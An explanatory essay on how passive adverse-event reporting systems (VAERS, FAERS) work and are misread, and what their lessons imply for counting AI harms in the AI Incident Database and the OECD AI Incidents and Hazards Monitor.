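# Passive adverse-event reporting (VAERS and FAERS) as a model for AI incident databases

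## VAERS: what open reporting of vaccine harms finds and where its counts mislead

Passive adverse-event reporting is used to monitor products for harm once they are in use. A public agency opens a database, and patients, doctors and manufacturers report health problems that followed a vaccination or a course of a drug. The two large US systems are the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which dates from 1990, and the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which covers drugs. More recently, researchers and international bodies have built collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the incidents monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. People in medicine have had decades longer to learn what such reports can reveal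 and how they are misread.

### Who reports, and what the reports contain

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manages VAERS with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines and drugs. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that anyone may file a report, including patients and their relatives. Health care providers and manufacturers must file some reports. A 1986 law requires providers to report officially listed illnesses that appear within a set time after vaccination, and any event that the manufacturer names as a reason to withhold further doses.

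A VAERS report gives the vaccine, the dates of vaccination and of the problem's onset, and the patient's demographic details, current illnesses and medicines, medical history and any earlier reactions to vaccines. Most reports concern mild problems such as fever or a sore arm. Federal law classes a report as serious if it involves death, life-threatening illness, a new or prolonged hospital stay, permanent disability or a birth defect. VAERS staff try to get more information about serious reports from clinicians.

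CDC and FDA accept every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem. An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The guide to interpreting data on the VAERS website explains why with an example. Millions of American babies receive vaccines each year, usually between two and six months of age, when the risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death syndrome is also greatest. Some will fall ill or die shortly after a vaccination by coincidence. A doctor who sees one such baby often cannot tell coincidence from cause, so the guide encourages providers to report everything. If they reported only what they already blamed on the vaccine, harms that nobody yet suspected would go unreported.

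This policy leaves the database with a mix of reports. The VAERS (2025) data use guide warns that they include both coincidental events and true reactions, and that patients have often received more than one vaccine. Some reports are false. The anesthesiologist Jim Laidler once reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report entered the database. VAERS deleted it only after a representative contacted him and he agreed.

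Epidemiologists call this kind of monitoring passive surveillance because it relies on people to send in reports. In active surveillance, researchers search the records of a known population for harms. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, for example, is a network of health care organizations whose electronic records show who received which vaccine, when, and what diagnoses followed. The records also cover members who did not receive a given vaccine, so researchers can compare how often an illness occurs in each group.

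That comparison needs four numbers: how many vaccinated people had the illness, how many did not, and the same two counts for unvaccinated people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* points out that the public VAERS data include only an incomplete version of the first count and none of the other three.

To turn a count of harms into a rate, an analyst must divide it by the number of people exposed or the number of uses. Fifty reports would mean one per 2,000 doses if 100,000 doses were given, and one per million if 50 million were given, but the list of reports would look the same. CDC notes that this denominator, the number of people vaccinated, is usually unavailable. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because providers reliably reported the doses they gave.

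VAERS can produce a signal, a pattern in reports that justifies an investigation but does not prove cause. A signal may be an unusually high number of reports, or a group of similar illnesses at a similar interval after the dose. Scientists can then look for the same pattern in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, where they have a comparison group.

### RotaShield: from 15 reports to a withdrawal

The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. In July 1999 the CDC published a report on 15 infants who developed intussusception after vaccination. In this condition, part of the bowel folds into the part next to it and causes a blockage. All 15 cases came from VAERS, according to *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

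Infants sometimes develop intussusception without any vaccine, and the CDC calculated in its 1999 report that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 infants would have done so within a week of a dose by chance alone. Fifteen reports were therefore not alarming in themselves, but their timing was more suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first dose of a three-dose series, whereas coincidental cases would be more spread out. The CDC also knew that VAERS receives only some of the cases that occur, so there were probably more than 15.

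The CDC said that the evidence suggested a causal link without establishing one. It recommended postponing further doses and began to investigate.

VAERS lacked a comparison group, so investigators had to supply one. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo, Massoudi and colleagues, 2001) compared the vaccination histories of 429 infants in 19 states who had the obstruction with those of 1,763 other infants. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The researchers estimated one additional case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Officials had early results by October 1999, when the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

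The trials before licensing were too small to confirm or rule out a risk of that size, but reports to a system open to every doctor in the country revealed it within a year. This was a favorable case for passive surveillance because intussusception is rare, serious and easy to recognize, and it appeared within days of the dose. A vaccine that slightly raised the frequency of a common illness, or caused one years later, would not have produced such a cluster.

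### How many harms go unreported

The VAERS guide states that the system receives reports of only a small fraction of adverse events and that the degree of underreporting "varies widely". Injections often cause sore arms, but few people report them. People are probably more likely to report serious and unexpected events, especially those that occur soon after vaccination, even if something else caused them.

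Critics of vaccines often say that fewer than 1 percent of vaccine adverse events reach VAERS. The figure comes from a 2010 report to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal agency that funds research on medical care. Ross Lazarus and colleagues at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care had built software to search electronic health records for possible reactions after vaccination. The software flagged 35,570 possible reactions among 1.4 million doses, or about 2.6 percent. The report gives the 1 percent figure as a general statement about underreporting and does not calculate it from these records, in which the reactions were unconfirmed. The figure is believable for all adverse events together, including sore arms, but for serious events it conflicts with the studies that measured reporting directly.

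Reporting sensitivity is the share of cases that reached the database. Researchers calculate it by dividing the number of reports by an independent estimate of how many cases occurred. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events*, took their estimates from epidemiological studies. They found that about seven in ten cases of paralytic polio caused by the live oral polio vaccine had reached VAERS, but fewer than one in a hundred rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine did.

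Miller, McNeil, Moro and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to two serious conditions, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis). For each vaccine, they compared reports per dose in VAERS with cases per dose in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which they used as the benchmark.

| Adverse event | Share of cases that reached VAERS | Multiplier needed to recover the true number | Study |
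|---|---|---|---|
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine | about 70% | about 1.4 | Rosenthal and Chen |
| Anaphylaxis, seven vaccines | 13–76% | 1.3–7.7 | Miller and colleagues |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, three vaccines | 12–64% | 1.6–8.3 | Miller and colleagues |
| Rash after MMR vaccine | under 1% | over 100 | Rosenthal and Chen |

The multiplier is 1 divided by the sensitivity, and it ranges from less than 2 to more than 100. Severity explains much of this range, but not why sensitivity for the same illness differs so much between vaccines. Publicity, where people are vaccinated and how readily doctors suspect the vaccine may all contribute. The estimates are rough because even a large active surveillance system records few cases of a very rare illness.

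So no single correction factor exists. Someone who relied on the 1 percent figure and multiplied reports of anaphylaxis by 100 would overstate the number of cases by a factor of 13 to 76. Even the right multiplier would only estimate how many cases of an illness followed vaccination, not how many the vaccine caused. The difference is small for anaphylaxis that begins minutes after an injection, but it can be large for Guillain-Barré syndrome, which also occurs in people who have not had a vaccine.

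### More reports without more harm

Publicity, payment, lawsuits or legal duties can also increase the number of reports when there is no more harm than before. This is called stimulated reporting. CDC warns that when more people hear about side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. The extra reports can hide a pattern that deserves attention, or make it seem that a vaccine has become more dangerous.

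Lawsuits influenced VAERS reporting in the early 2000s, when families were suing over thimerosal, a vaccine preservative containing mercury, which they blamed for autism. In *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source*, Goodman and Nordin (2006) found that most VAERS reports about thimerosal, and many about autism, were connected with litigation. The children's conditions may have been real, but the timing and number of the reports depended on the progress of the lawsuits. Because yearly counts of autism reports partly reflected legal activity, Goodman and Nordin warned against relying on VAERS for trends.

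Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Until May 8, 2025, the public VAERS files showed only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. CDC and FDA then added all the follow-up reports, including those from other people about the same event. This increased the number of reports in the files but not the number of adverse events.

Payment may be the next stimulus to VAERS reporting. On October 8, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CDC and FDA, announced measures on vaccine injury that it said were meant to improve how the government identifies, documents, investigates and responds to health problems (HHS, 2026). *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026), a Reuters report, describes four measures: a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report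 problems after vaccination, an update of VAERS, a requirement that electronic health records capture vaccine-related adverse events, and a proposal to reimburse physicians for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he took office, presented the package as a refusal to "dismiss or gaslight" patients and families.

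There is a reasonable case for paying doctors to file VAERS reports, since filing takes time out of a clinic day and underreporting is a real weakness. Scott grants this in his article for CIDRAP and welcomes the easier forms. He objects to the payment and the clinic because both collect opinions that a vaccine caused an illness without checking them. Recorded injuries would then increase even if actual injuries did not.

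The payment rule has since advanced, but it differs from the October description. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, had already proposed a new billing code in July. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), a doctor could bill for each 15 minutes spent diagnosing and treating vaccine adverse effects. The doctor would have to document that the problem came after a vaccination and do an assessment to rule out other causes. On November 4, CMS announced that it was finalizing separate billing for the time needed to diagnose, treat and counsel these patients.

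This is probably the payment that HHS had in mind. Neither the academy's account of the code nor the CMS statement about the new billing mentions a VAERS report, so it is unclear whether a doctor must file one or is paid for doing so. The July conditions partly meet Scott's objection because they call for a search for other causes, but they leave unclear whether the doctor may still bill if that search finds another cause.

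The fee schedule was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so any effect on VAERS has yet to appear. Any increase in reports may be mostly among older patients, whom Medicare covers, and a comparison of 2027 with earlier years would have to account for that.

### The dispute over child deaths after COVID-19 vaccination

The most serious recent argument about VAERS is over deaths reported after COVID-19 vaccination. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, told his staff in an internal memo that the vaccines had killed at least 10 children. Axios' *FDA official threatens tougher standards for vaccines* reported that the number came from an initial review of 96 deaths in VAERS, and that the memo did not explain how the agency had established the link. The vaccine researcher Paul Offit called it science "by press release". Prasad used the finding to argue for stricter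 trials of new vaccines.

The FDA's review, dated December 5, 2025, became public in 2026, when Senator Ron Johnson attached it to a letter to Kennedy. It covered 96 child deaths reported by August 14, 2025. According to BioSpace, a trade publication, the reviewers classed none as certainly related to vaccination, two as probably related and seven as possibly related. They used "probable" when another cause was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and "possible" when another cause could also explain the death. Most of the nine involved myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is a known, rare side effect of these vaccines.

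The memo's count of ten deaths is close to the review's nine, so the two differ mainly in how strong a claim they make. The memo asserted that the children had died because of the vaccine, while the review supports the weaker claim that the vaccine may have caused up to nine of the deaths and probably caused two. The review rated no case "certain", but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the cause of a single death can seldom be known for certain.

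Johnson concluded instead that the "raw number of reports" should have raised the alarm. But COVID-19 vaccines met every condition for stimulated reporting. They received enormous publicity, hundreds of millions of doses were given, and their emergency authorizations required providers to report every death after vaccination, whatever its apparent cause.

Prasad also argued in his memo that the real number was higher than 10, because a passive system misses deaths and because the reviewers had given the vaccine the benefit of the doubt. He was very likely right that deaths went unreported. If ten million children were vaccinated in an age group where 15 in every 100,000 die each year, about 120 of them would die within 30 days of a given dose from cancers, accidents and other causes unrelated to the vaccine. Far more than ten million American children received the vaccine, yet VAERS held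 only 96 deaths over several years.

The missing reports cannot simply be counted as support for Prasad, because by the same arithmetic many of those deaths would be coincidental. A doctor has little reason to connect a car crash with a vaccination three weeks earlier, whereas a teenager's sudden death from myocarditis a few days after a dose is the kind of case most likely to be reported. The 96 reports therefore probably contain a larger share of vaccine-caused deaths than the unreported ones do, and scaling up the nine suspicious cases in proportion would exaggerate the total. A multiplier for anaphylaxis or Guillain-Barré syndrome doesn't apply to deaths either, because the law separately required deaths to be reported.

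Prasad's conclusion could still be correct. If the vaccine caused the deaths he counted, and doctors missed even one similar case, perhaps because nobody performed an autopsy, then the true number is above 10. Both conditions need evidence from outside VAERS. Autopsies and examination of heart tissue can strengthen or weaken the case that the vaccine caused a particular death. Active surveillance can compare death rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, although it may not detect a few extra deaths among many millions.

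## FAERS: looking for drug risks without knowing how many people took the drug

For COVID-19 vaccines, VAERS analysts knew how many doses providers had given. FAERS has no such figures for the drugs it covers, so analysts have developed ways to search for drug risks using only the reports.

### Manufacturers' duties and the move to a new system

Drug manufacturers must send the FDA the adverse event reports they receive, while doctors, pharmacists and patients may report voluntarily. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that manufacturers file an "expedited" report for an event that had a serious outcome and does not appear on the drug's label. Their other reports are "non-expedited".

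On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved FAERS data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). According to the FDA, its seven older databases cost about $37 million a year and were hard to search. The public can now look up reports about drugs, vaccines and cosmetics in one dashboard, and new reports appear daily instead of quarterly. The agency planned to add medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May.

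The FDA lists VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, but the change affects only how people view the vaccine data. Fiscus (2026) points out in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that people still report to VAERS in the same way and under the same rules.

Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million drug reports on the day AEMS opened, and more than 38 percent of them did not give the patient's age. The arthritis drug Humira had the most reports of any product, about 663,000, which partly reflects how many people take it and how long it has been on sale.

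Users must accept a disclaimer before they can search the drug data. It warns that the reports alone cannot show how often an event occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or whether it is more common with one drug than another. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug and device companies, welcomed the disclaimer because its lawyers can remind opposing expert witnesses that they accepted it. Fiscus expects more people to misuse the vaccine data anyway, because the dashboard is easy to search and leaves out much of the detail about each case.

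### Comparing shares of reports

Without a denominator, analysts use the rest of the database for comparison. In a disproportionality analysis, they test whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the four counts that this requires:

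| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

Two common measures are the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR):

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

In this table, b and d count reports of other problems. Epidemiologists use a similar-looking table to compare people who took a drug with people who did not, but their b and d count people who did not have the event, most of whom would never appear in FAERS.

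Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, 30 of which mention liver failure, and all other drugs together have 200,000 reports, 1,000 of which mention it. Liver failure appears in 3 percent of the drug's reports and 0.5 percent of the reports for other drugs, so the PRR is 6. The ROR is about 6.2.

If people had sent half as many reports of every kind, the drug would have 15 reports of liver failure among 500, and the other drugs would have 500 among 100,000. The PRR would still be 6, because uniform underreporting doesn't change either proportion. It would also stay at 6 if people reported only half of all problems with this one drug. If they reported only half of all liver failures, whatever the drug, it would barely change.

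The ratio is much more sensitive to a change in how often people report this particular event with this particular drug, and publicity can cause such a change. If news coverage prompts 30 more reports of liver failures that would otherwise have gone unreported, liver failure accounts for 60 of the drug's 1,030 reports, and the PRR rises to about 11.7 even though no more patients have been harmed.

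Even without publicity, a PRR of 6 does not mean the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. A drug that doubled the frequency of every adverse event could have a PRR of 1 for all of them, since each event's share of the drug's reports would stay the same. Cutroneo and colleagues cite studies that compared disproportionality measures with risks estimated in epidemiological research and found only weak to moderate correlations. They also cite a review of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence of causation or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs.

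Analysts often flag a drug-event pair for attention if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square value is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Small counts are still a problem. If chance alone would produce 0.02 reports of a rare combination, a single report is 50 times the expected number, and a database with thousands of drugs and events will contain many such coincidences.

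Bayesian methods pull these extreme ratios toward 1, most strongly when there are few reports. This is called shrinkage. *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple version for FAERS that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. One report against an expected 0.02 then gives a ratio of about 2.9 instead of 50. With 100 reports against an expected 2, the unadjusted ratio is again 50, but the adjusted one is about 40 because it is based on many more reports.

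When a ratio is high, clinicians still need to read the reports and consider whether the timing, the patient's history or other medicines suggest another cause. The public FAERS files lack the written case descriptions, so outside researchers may have to request them under freedom of information law. When FDA staff identify a potential signal, they add it to a public quarterly list. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug means the agency is evaluating the risk, and that the evaluation may lead to a new warning, a withdrawal or no action.

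Applying disproportionality analysis to AI incidents would require many reports about many products, with the harms classified in the same way, but it would not require a count of how often people use each system. FAERS has millions of reports and uses a standard medical dictionary to code them.

### Masking, duplicates and the disease being treated

Because the PRR compares a drug with everything else in the database, reports about other drugs can hide a signal, which is called masking. In the liver failure example, suppose lawsuits over a different drug prompt 4,000 more reports of liver failure. The other drugs now have 5,000 liver failure reports among 204,000 total reports, or about 2.5 percent, and the first drug's PRR falls from 6 to about 1.2. An analyst would no longer flag it, although its own reports have not changed.

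Analysts can check for masking by removing the dominant drug's reports and recalculating the ratio. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Masking is therefore probably a minor problem for most signals, but a low PRR is still not evidence that a drug is safe.

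Duplicates can have the opposite effect. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same case, and software may not match their reports if the details differ. If ten of the 30 liver failure reports were copies, the true PRR would be about 4. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that FAERS contains some extreme duplication and that no method reliably finds all of it, so they recommend checking individual reports by eye.

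The disease that a drug treats may itself cause the adverse event. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, so a diabetes drug can have a high ratio for pancreatitis even if it is harmless. This is called confounding by indication, where "indication" means the condition treated. Some reports mistakenly list the disease itself as the adverse event. *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* (2023) cites an estimate that this happens in about 5 percent of a drug's FAERS reports.

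Analysts can reduce confounding by comparing a drug only with others for the same disease, but this can hide a real risk that the drugs share. Many cancer drugs damage the heart, so heart damage from a new one may not stand out in that comparison. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

### How well the method finds known side effects

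Harpaz and colleagues tested FAERS on drugs whose effects were already known. They chose 165 established side effects and 194 drug-event pairs that were very unlikely to be linked, but had to drop 12 of these 359 pairs for lack of data. The events were heart attack, acute kidney failure, acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

A randomly chosen real side effect has a higher FAERS score than a randomly chosen pairing of a drug and event with no known link about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Combining FAERS with insurance claims and web search logs raised the figure to 87 percent.

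These results probably overstate how well FAERS detects side effects. Doctors and regulators often learn of side effects from such reports, so the list of established effects is weighted toward those that FAERS can detect. Harpaz and colleagues also ran a harder test with 62 side effects that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, using only data from before each change. A combination of FAERS, insurance claims and medical literature detected them 7 to 22 months earlier on average than FAERS alone, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. About one in ten went undetected even at the highest false alarm rate.

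The false alarms matter more in routine screening than in the first test, because real effects made up almost half the test cases but are much rarer in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 combinations of drug and event are real effects, and a method flags 70 of them along with 10 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive 70 real effects and 990 false alarms.

More complex statistical models can adjust for some of the distortions in the reports. *Evaluation of four machine learning models for signal detection* compared four on FAERS data. Logistic regression, an older technique that can account for several factors at once, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, identified true signals better than the other two. But no model can recover information that reporters left out, such as the missing ages.

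### Do warnings and new drugs attract extra reports?

Many researchers assume that an FDA warning will cause a surge in reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing the number of reports about a drug in the six months before and after an alert. Since reports may rise for other reasons, the study made the same comparison around a sham alert for each drug, set at an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one.

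Only 43 of the 100 drugs Hoffman and colleagues studied had a long enough history for the sham test. Reports rose by at least 1 percent after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50 percent after seven of each. The researchers concluded that alerts do not substantially affect most reporting to FAERS, although they found clear exceptions.

For the specific side effects named in the alerts, the median change in reports from the year before to the year after was an increase of 59 percent for sham alerts and a decrease of 5 percent for real ones. The year after each sham alert was also the year before the real one, so reports of these side effects were often rising before the FDA issued its warning, perhaps because of the same evidence or publicity that led the agency to act. The study is reasonable evidence that an alert seldom causes a further jump, but it cannot show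 that publicity has little effect, and the researchers had no data on media coverage. A company that analyzed FAERS data commercially paid for the study and employed four of its five authors.

In the European study *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (2020), Segec, Slattery and colleagues followed 11 medicines that regulators had added to a public list for closer monitoring. Again, reports did not jump immediately, but they did rise gradually afterwards.

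Reports about individual drugs can follow a different pattern. Hoffman and colleagues cite FDA research that found a large increase in reports of severe muscle damage with statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, after a warning about one of them, cerivastatin. Lawsuits can also affect reporting. *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia* (2026), a study of involuntary muscle contractions, found that lawyers had submitted a substantial share of the FAERS reports and warned that this may have inflated the ratios for some drugs.

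Researchers have also long suspected that reports peak soon after a drug's approval and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. In a separate study of 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, Hoffman and some of the same colleagues concluded that the effect may be less of a concern in FAERS than it once was. Cutroneo and colleagues likewise caution that it does not apply to every drug. They suggest tracking the ratio over time when publicity might explain a signal. A signal that appeared before the publicity is harder to dismiss.

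### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, is one of the GLP-1 receptor agonists, drugs that mimic a gut hormone and reduce appetite. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior in people taking these drugs (FDA, 2026). According to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*, a Reuters search that year found 265 such reports since 2010 for these and similar medicines.

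Some of these patients would probably have had suicidal thoughts without the drugs. The labels of the weight-loss versions had also warned of suicidal thoughts since their approval, because of experience with older weight-loss drugs. These warnings may have made doctors and patients more likely to notice and report such thoughts.

The FDA first looked at clinical trials, where patients on a placebo provide the comparison that FAERS lacks. A preliminary review published in January 2024 found no link between GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts or behavior, but each trial had too few cases for a precise answer. The agency then pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had taken a GLP-1 drug. Suicidal thoughts and behavior, depression, and anxiety were no more common in that group than among patients on a placebo.

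The FDA also used Sentinel, its active surveillance system, to study insurance claims from about 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes. Roughly half had started a GLP-1 drug and the rest had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes medicine. Because everyone had diabetes, the disease was less likely to explain any difference between the groups. After adjusting for other differences, the FDA found no increased risk of intentional self-harm with GLP-1 drugs, including among patients who also had obesity.

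On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the labels of Wegovy and two other weight-loss drugs, Saxenda and Zepbound. The decision has good support because the trials and the claims data have different weaknesses. The trials covered suicidal thoughts but recorded few cases. The claims study was much larger, but it measured self-harm, so it would have missed people who had suicidal thoughts but did not harm themselves. The FDA's announcement does not give the margin of error for either result, so it is unclear how large an increase the trials and the claims study could have missed.

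## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor: what their counts can show

The FDA could check the reports about semaglutide against clinical trials and insurance claims, but no public body has comparable records of who uses an AI system and what happens to them afterwards. Researchers who study AI harms often start with the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, two public collections drawn mainly from the news.

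### How an event enters each database

The AIID opened in 2020, and Sean McGregor described it in a 2021 paper. It is meant to make AI failures less likely to recur. It was partly inspired by a catalog that gives each known software security flaw a standard reference number, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. Most reports are news articles, though contributors also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, while some also run searches or set up keyword alerts.

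Human editors then decide whether the article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. An allegation is enough, so the AIID, like VAERS, accepts cases without proof of cause. Its definition also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

If the event is already in the database, the editors attach the article to the existing entry, so one incident can have many reports. In 2024 the AIID held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the number of reports is a poor measure of how much attention an incident received, because it depends on what contributors chose to submit.

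OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects its material automatically. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into an event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model then checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

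The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Hazards can be quite speculative. At the start of December 2026, the newest entry the OECD displayed was about warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices.

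### Totals, and why they differ

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the entries | Contributors and human editors | Software and language models |
| Total in about mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Newest incident numbered 1697 (September 2026) | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| Recent counts | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026 |

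The recent counts come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The AIID's 1697 is an identification number, not a total.

The monitor is still growing quickly. Its methodology page gives two averages, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. The higher one fits recent growth better, since the OECD's displayed total rose by about 600 in the three weeks to December 1, or 28 a day.

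Automatic collection in many languages explains much of the difference between the databases, but the monitor also contains more duplicates. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of a lawsuit or an investigation may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

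Duplicates do not account for the whole gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and used language models to remove OECD entries without actual harm and merge records of the same event. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and had no match in the other two. Some duplicates probably survived, because the models were instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain.

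Yearly counts also depend on which date a researcher uses. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the database's date for the incident, the database's date was a median of 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. Stanford HAI notes that AIID totals for past years continue to change as editors add older cases.

One such case, which appeared on the AI Incident Database home page in September 2026, was the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for using license-plate readers to track his estranged wife. Three days later the database added a similar case from California. Two police officers misusing the same company's system may be a signal worth investigating, but a contributor who read about one case may have looked for others. The entry dates cannot show whether this kind of stalking has become more common.

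### Harms that nobody writes about

Patients, doctors and manufacturers can report directly to VAERS and FAERS. Most AI harms reach the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD monitor only if a journalist writes about them, and the AIID also needs a contributor to submit the article. Richards, Benn and Zilka warn that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media, and that almost all of these submissions come from English-language sources.

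Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps at which a harm can fail to reach an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half the harms that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2 percent would enter the database.

A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media passes these steps easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

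Other harms are private or build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. None of its cases includes a child's own account. People may also hide what they do with AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of unauthorized use at work or university, which may be common but seldom reported.

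None of these studies measures what share of harms the databases miss. Rosenthal and Chen could do this for VAERS because they had independent estimates of how many cases had occurred, and such estimates are rare for AI. Epidemiologists can sometimes use the overlap between two lists instead. If few cases appear on both lists, they infer that many others are probably missing from both. This works best when the lists are independent, but both AI databases rely on the press. A harm that journalists ignored would usually be missing from both, so the overlap would make the databases look more complete than they are.

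The pattern of underreporting may also differ from that in medicine. Serious events are more likely than mild ones to reach VAERS, whereas journalists also look for novelty. The hundredth person to lose money to a voice-cloning scam may suffer as much as the first but is less likely to make the news.

### What a single entry represents

A VAERS report normally concerns one patient. An AIID incident can also concern one person, such as the Australian woman whose medical record falsely stated that she used psychedelic mushrooms after an AI system transcribed her appointment. But the database also has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could have made a separate entry for every family, and Paeth and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to decide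 where one incident ends and another begins.

Counting individual harms instead of incidents can change the total greatly. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID incidents from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. They then used a language model to estimate how many individual harms these entries described, and got a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Two entries about large numbers of users or chatbots accounted for almost all of the estimated harms.

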